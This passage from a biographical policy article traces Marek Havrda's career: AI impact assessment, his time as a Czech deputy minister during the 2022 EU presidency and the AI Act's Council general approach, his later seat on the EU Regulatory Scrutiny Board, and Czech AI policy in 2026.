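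Havrda's role in this is uncertain. The Prague European Summit credits him with leading the development of the assessment method. GoodAI said only that he took part in developing the UNESCO agreement, in its farewell notice. Both statements could be true, since he could have led the work on one part of a much larger text, but the claim that he led it comes from his speaker profile.

### Impact assessment in law and in practice

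Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. The same requirement applies to firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. They must all describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it could affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. The requirement was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

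This duty covers roughly the first half of Havrda and Rakova's process. An organisation has to identify the groups at risk and the possible harms, but it does not have to measure well-being before and after or find a comparison group. The duty would probably not apply to Company X's assistant, because it is a consumer product that parents use at home.

Outside the Act, organisations have many voluntary methods available. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* lists methods including Dutch and Danish human rights assessments and a risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency. In November 2021, IEEE also authorised a project to write practical guidance on applying its 7010 standard.

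Evidence of how AI systems affect people is scarce. Züger, State and Winter (2026), in *Impact Matters!*, find that even projects promoted as "AI for good" lack evaluations of their real effects, and propose an audit method. A 2025 review, *Toward Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence for Users’ Digital Well-Being*, reports a lack of well-validated, widely applicable tools for measuring AI's short-term and long-term effects on well-being.

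Researchers can nevertheless run the kind of trial Havrda and Rakova had in mind. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) tested an AI-powered mental health app in a randomised trial with 1,964 Mexican women who had mild to severe psychological distress. They also set out to examine whether such apps displace psychotherapy, an indirect effect that a company could easily miss by looking only at how people used its product.

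## What part has he had in Czech government work on AI and European affairs?

The Czech government adopted its first national AI strategy in May 2019, while Havrda was at GoodAI. The Ministry of Industry and Trade coordinated the work. The strategy covered research, funding, education, law, ethics, the use of AI by companies and public bodies, and its effects on jobs.

Havrda has no documented part in the strategy. He had advised two other ministries and sat on the government's impact assessment board, but the board examines bills, not strategies. Those posts and GoodAI's standing in Prague are the only grounds for linking him to the strategy, and they are too little to credit him with any of its contents.

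Havrda came closer to a national role in early 2020, at the first meeting of the OECD's network of AI experts in Paris. GoodAI announced in a headline that it "represents the Czech Republic" there. It reported that Havrda presented the company's own plan for practical AI governance to an audience that included governments, DeepMind, OpenAI and UNESCO. The OECD's directory of AI experts lists him as a business member, so the headline probably means that GoodAI was the Czech participant, not that the government sent him as its representative.

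### Deputy to a minister without a ministry

Mikuláš Bek became Minister for European Affairs on 17 December 2021, according to his official Czech government profile, *Mikuláš Bek*. GoodAI announced Havrda's appointment as a deputy minister about seven weeks later.

The Czech Republic needs a single position in each EU negotiation, but the expertise is spread across many ministries. The Office of the Government, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, brings the ministries' views together. Its Section for European Affairs prepares the positions and the instructions for Czech negotiators. The section now has a department for digital policy that covers AI, according to the Czech government's *Organisational Structure*.

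Havrda's post was on the political side, in the minister's own small team, and he did not run this section. The state secretary for European affairs, a civil servant, runs it and represents the government at preparatory meetings in Brussels. Milena Hrdinková took up that post in February 2019 after a formal selection procedure, as the government announced in *Milena Hrdinková, the new State Secretary for European Affairs, will take office* (2019).

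The best description of that team comes from Adam Volt, who ran the minister's office from May 2023 to December 2025. In an interview for Aspen Institute Central Europe's *Přepis rozhovoru s respondentem* (2026), Volt counted 13 people, including deputies. The minister had no ministry or civil servants of his own. Two political deputies stood in for him at cabinet meetings or in Brussels when he was away. The human rights commissioner was also a deputy, but only formally. Volt was describing the years after Bek, but he inherited much of the structure from Bek's time, so Havrda probably worked under similar conditions.

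Volt saw the office mainly as a mediator between ministries that disagreed, for example over the EU's long-term budget or environmental policy. Other ministries tended to treat a minister without a department as the weaker party. On important questions, the office often needed the support of a larger ministry, such as interior or industry, to get its way.

The office also had very little time. Czech ministries normally have 20 days to comment on each other's drafts. For an EU position, the deadline can be a few days or even hours, and the text passes automatically if nobody objects. Volt recalled cases in which the office blocked a position on political grounds and supplied the detailed reasons several hours later. This is almost the reverse of an impact assessment, in which the analysis comes before the decision. Someone with Havrda's training could still be useful there, but mostly for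 knowing in advance which objections could be justified.

GoodAI expected him to work on climate, environment and digital governance. The Prague European Summit describes the job more broadly, as helping to coordinate Czech positions on EU policies and supporting the country's presidency of the Council of the EU. Neither account shows how the deputies divided the work after he started.

### What the presidency involved

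In the Council of the EU, ministers from the 27 member states negotiate laws, most of which also need the European Parliament's approval. Member states take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months. The presiding country's ministers chair most Council meetings, and its officials chair the working groups that prepare them. They set the timetable, draft compromises, and negotiate with the Parliament for all the member states. The presidency gives a country considerable influence over the pace and wording of a law, but less freedom to argue for its own interests, because other governments expect the chair to be fair.

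The Czech Republic held the presidency of the Council of the EU from July to December 2022. It had been preparing since 2018, and more than 20 documents on the preparations had gone to the cabinet, according to Úřad vlády ČR's *Předsednictví ČR v Radě Evropské unie*. Much of the organisation was therefore in place before Havrda arrived.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed the purpose of the presidency. The Czech government chose five priorities: refugees and Ukraine's recovery, energy security, defence and cybersecurity, economic resilience, and democratic institutions. As gas and electricity prices soared, energy ministers held five extraordinary meetings on top of their regular ones, according to the government's closing report. Work on climate policy continued. For instance, member states agreed common positions on the energy performance of buildings in October and on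 methane emissions in December.

Havrda's one well-documented public contribution is an online address to the Institute of International and European Affairs (IIEA), an Irish think tank, shortly before the Czech EU presidency began. He spoke about Ukraine's place in Europe, energy security, transatlantic relations, defence and cyber threats, according to the summary in IIEA's *Priorities of the Czech Presidency of the EU*. The summary doesn't mention AI, but it shows him presenting the whole programme to a foreign audience, a wider job than covering the three subjects GoodAI had listed.

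### The AI Act

The AI Act was the largest piece of AI legislation before the Council that year. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021. It would ban a few uses of AI, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and leave most other systems alone or require only that people know they are dealing with AI. Slovenia and France had already worked through parts of the text during their own presidencies.

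Ivan Bartoš, the Deputy Prime Minister for Digitalisation, was responsible for the file. IAPP's *Upcoming Czech presidency prioritizing digital approach* reported that he wanted a "general approach" on both the AI Act and the Data Act, a separate law on access to data. A general approach is the position member states agree among themselves before they negotiate with the Parliament. Much remained to be settled, and Biometric Update's *Will Czech Republic reach its AI, digital identity goals* quoted Bartoš as saying in an interview, "We don't even have a definition of artificial intelligence."

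Czech industry thought the government was moving too fast. On 7 November the AI platform of the Confederation of Industry wrote to Bartoš, Bek and the industry minister, Jozef Síkela, in an *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022). The platform asked for more time to discuss such a complicated law, according to the confederation's summary, *An open letter to discuss the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). The choice of recipients suggests companies thought Bek's office had some say in the matter, although Bartoš was in charge.

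The ministers approved the general approach unanimously on 6 December 2022, with Bartoš in the chair. It changed the Commission's proposal in several ways:

| Subject | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Council's position, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Machine learning, logic-based systems, and statistical and search methods | Machine learning and logic-based systems that have some autonomy |
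| Scoring people on their social behaviour | A ban for public authorities | A ban for companies as well |
| High-risk systems | All systems with a listed use | An exception for systems that play only a minor part in a decision |
| General-purpose AI | No specific rules | Some of the high-risk requirements, with the details to follow |
| Exclusions | Military uses | Military, defence, national security and research uses |

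The narrower definition was meant to keep ordinary software out of the law, and the exception for high-risk systems had a similar purpose. Recruitment is a listed high-risk use, so a program that ranks job applicants would have to meet the full requirements, while one that only puts their applications into a standard layout might not.

The position also allowed police to use live face recognition to identify people in public places in certain cases where this was strictly necessary. These exceptions were among the most disputed parts of the law, and the Parliament later argued for a complete ban on live identification.

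General-purpose AI means systems with many possible uses, such as the models behind chatbots. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the ministers met, and few people yet knew how important such systems would become. The Council proposed that the Commission carry out a consultation and a detailed impact assessment before deciding how the high-risk requirements would apply to these systems. This approach was cautious, but it would have left companies without firm rules for some time. The final law instead set separate obligations for the developers of general-purpose models.

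Bartoš called the result "a delicate balance" between innovation and fundamental rights in a statement published by the Council of the EU. In the Czech press release *EU ministers for digitalisation meet in Brussels* (2022), he credited the country's diplomats with finding unanimous agreement on two of the presidency's digital laws, this one and the European digital identity wallet. Ministers discussed only a progress report on the Data Act, so Bartoš achieved one of the two general approaches he had hoped for.

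Havrda may well have worked on the AI Act. He knew the subject, GoodAI expected digital governance to be part of his brief, and his minister's office coordinated Czech positions. But no speech, interview or meeting record shows him negotiating it, and the public credit belongs to Bartoš and the diplomats. The text does not obviously reflect his research either. The part of the final law closest to his method, the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, was not in the Council's position. The Parliament added it to its own version in June 2023. The two institutions reached a deal that December, and the law came into force in August 2024.

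The presidency also supported a Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, held in Prague in December 2022. Havrda had worked on UNESCO's ethics recommendation, but it is not known whether he helped organise the forum.

### From Prague back to Brussels

It is unclear when Havrda left the Czech government. The latest dated evidence of him as deputy minister is from 2022. Bek moved to the Ministry of Education in May 2023, and Martin Dvořák, a diplomat and former deputy foreign minister, replaced him, according to the Government of the Czech Republic's *Martin Dvořák*. Havrda may have left then, since new ministers often replace deputies.

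In its interview of 4 November 2025, Volt mentioned Pavlína Žáková, previously the minister's chief adviser, as one of Dvořák's deputies. It also mentioned a male deputy without naming him, who could have been Havrda or somebody else. The government changed in December 2025, and there is no sign that Havrda served in the new one.

By then, or soon afterwards, Havrda had a different job. The European Commission's *Members of the Regulatory Scrutiny Board* lists him as a member of the board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments. The page is undated, but it dates from 2025 or later because it names Leopoldo Rubinacci as chair. Rubinacci was a deputy head of the Directorate-General for Trade and Economic Security when The Brussels Times' *Italian trade veteran named chair of EU body overseeing legislation scrutiny* reported his appointment, and the department took that name under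 the Commission that began work in December 2024.

Havrda can't have held both posts at once. The board's nine members work for it full-time and have no other policy duties, according to the European Commission. They serve three-year terms, which can be extended by up to one year in exceptional circumstances. Besides the chair, four are senior Commission officials and four are outside experts. Havrda was on long-term leave from the Commission while at GoodAI, so he could have joined as either an official or an outside expert.

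The board does much the same work as the Czech board he had served on, but has more power. If it gives a negative opinion, the Commission must revise the assessment to address the board's concerns, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission's leaders can still go ahead with a proposal after a second negative opinion, but they must do so openly. The Ombudsman also asked the Commission to make sure that the board had enough expertise in social and environmental policy as well as economics. Havrda has a doctorate in social policy.

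His place on the board may let him influence future EU technology law, since major proposals normally need an impact assessment. But the board does not choose policy, and it issues its opinions collectively.

### Czech AI policy in 2026

The current Czech AI strategy, which runs to 2030, replaced the 2019 one in July 2024. The Ministry of Industry and Trade again led the work. The strategy has separate sections on security, public administration, and AI skills and the labour market. The government carries it out through action plans that it can update as the technology changes.

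The other main task has been a Czech law to apply the AI Act. The law has to settle who enforces the Act's rules on AI systems and how, but it does not need to repeat them, because EU regulations are binding without national legislation. The draft gives the leading role to the Czech Telecommunication Office, which already regulates phone and internet companies, and leaves some areas to specialised bodies such as the central bank. It also provides for a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies can test new systems under official supervision before selling them.

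In January 2026 the government appointed Lukáš Kačena as its commissioner for AI. He had been director of prg.ai, a Prague organisation that connects universities, companies and public bodies working on AI. He still held that post in early 2024, when *prg.ai newsletter #39* (2024) reported his television comments on AI's effect on the labour market. Like Havrda four years earlier, he came to government from Prague's AI community, but unlike Havrda's, his government post was devoted entirely to AI.
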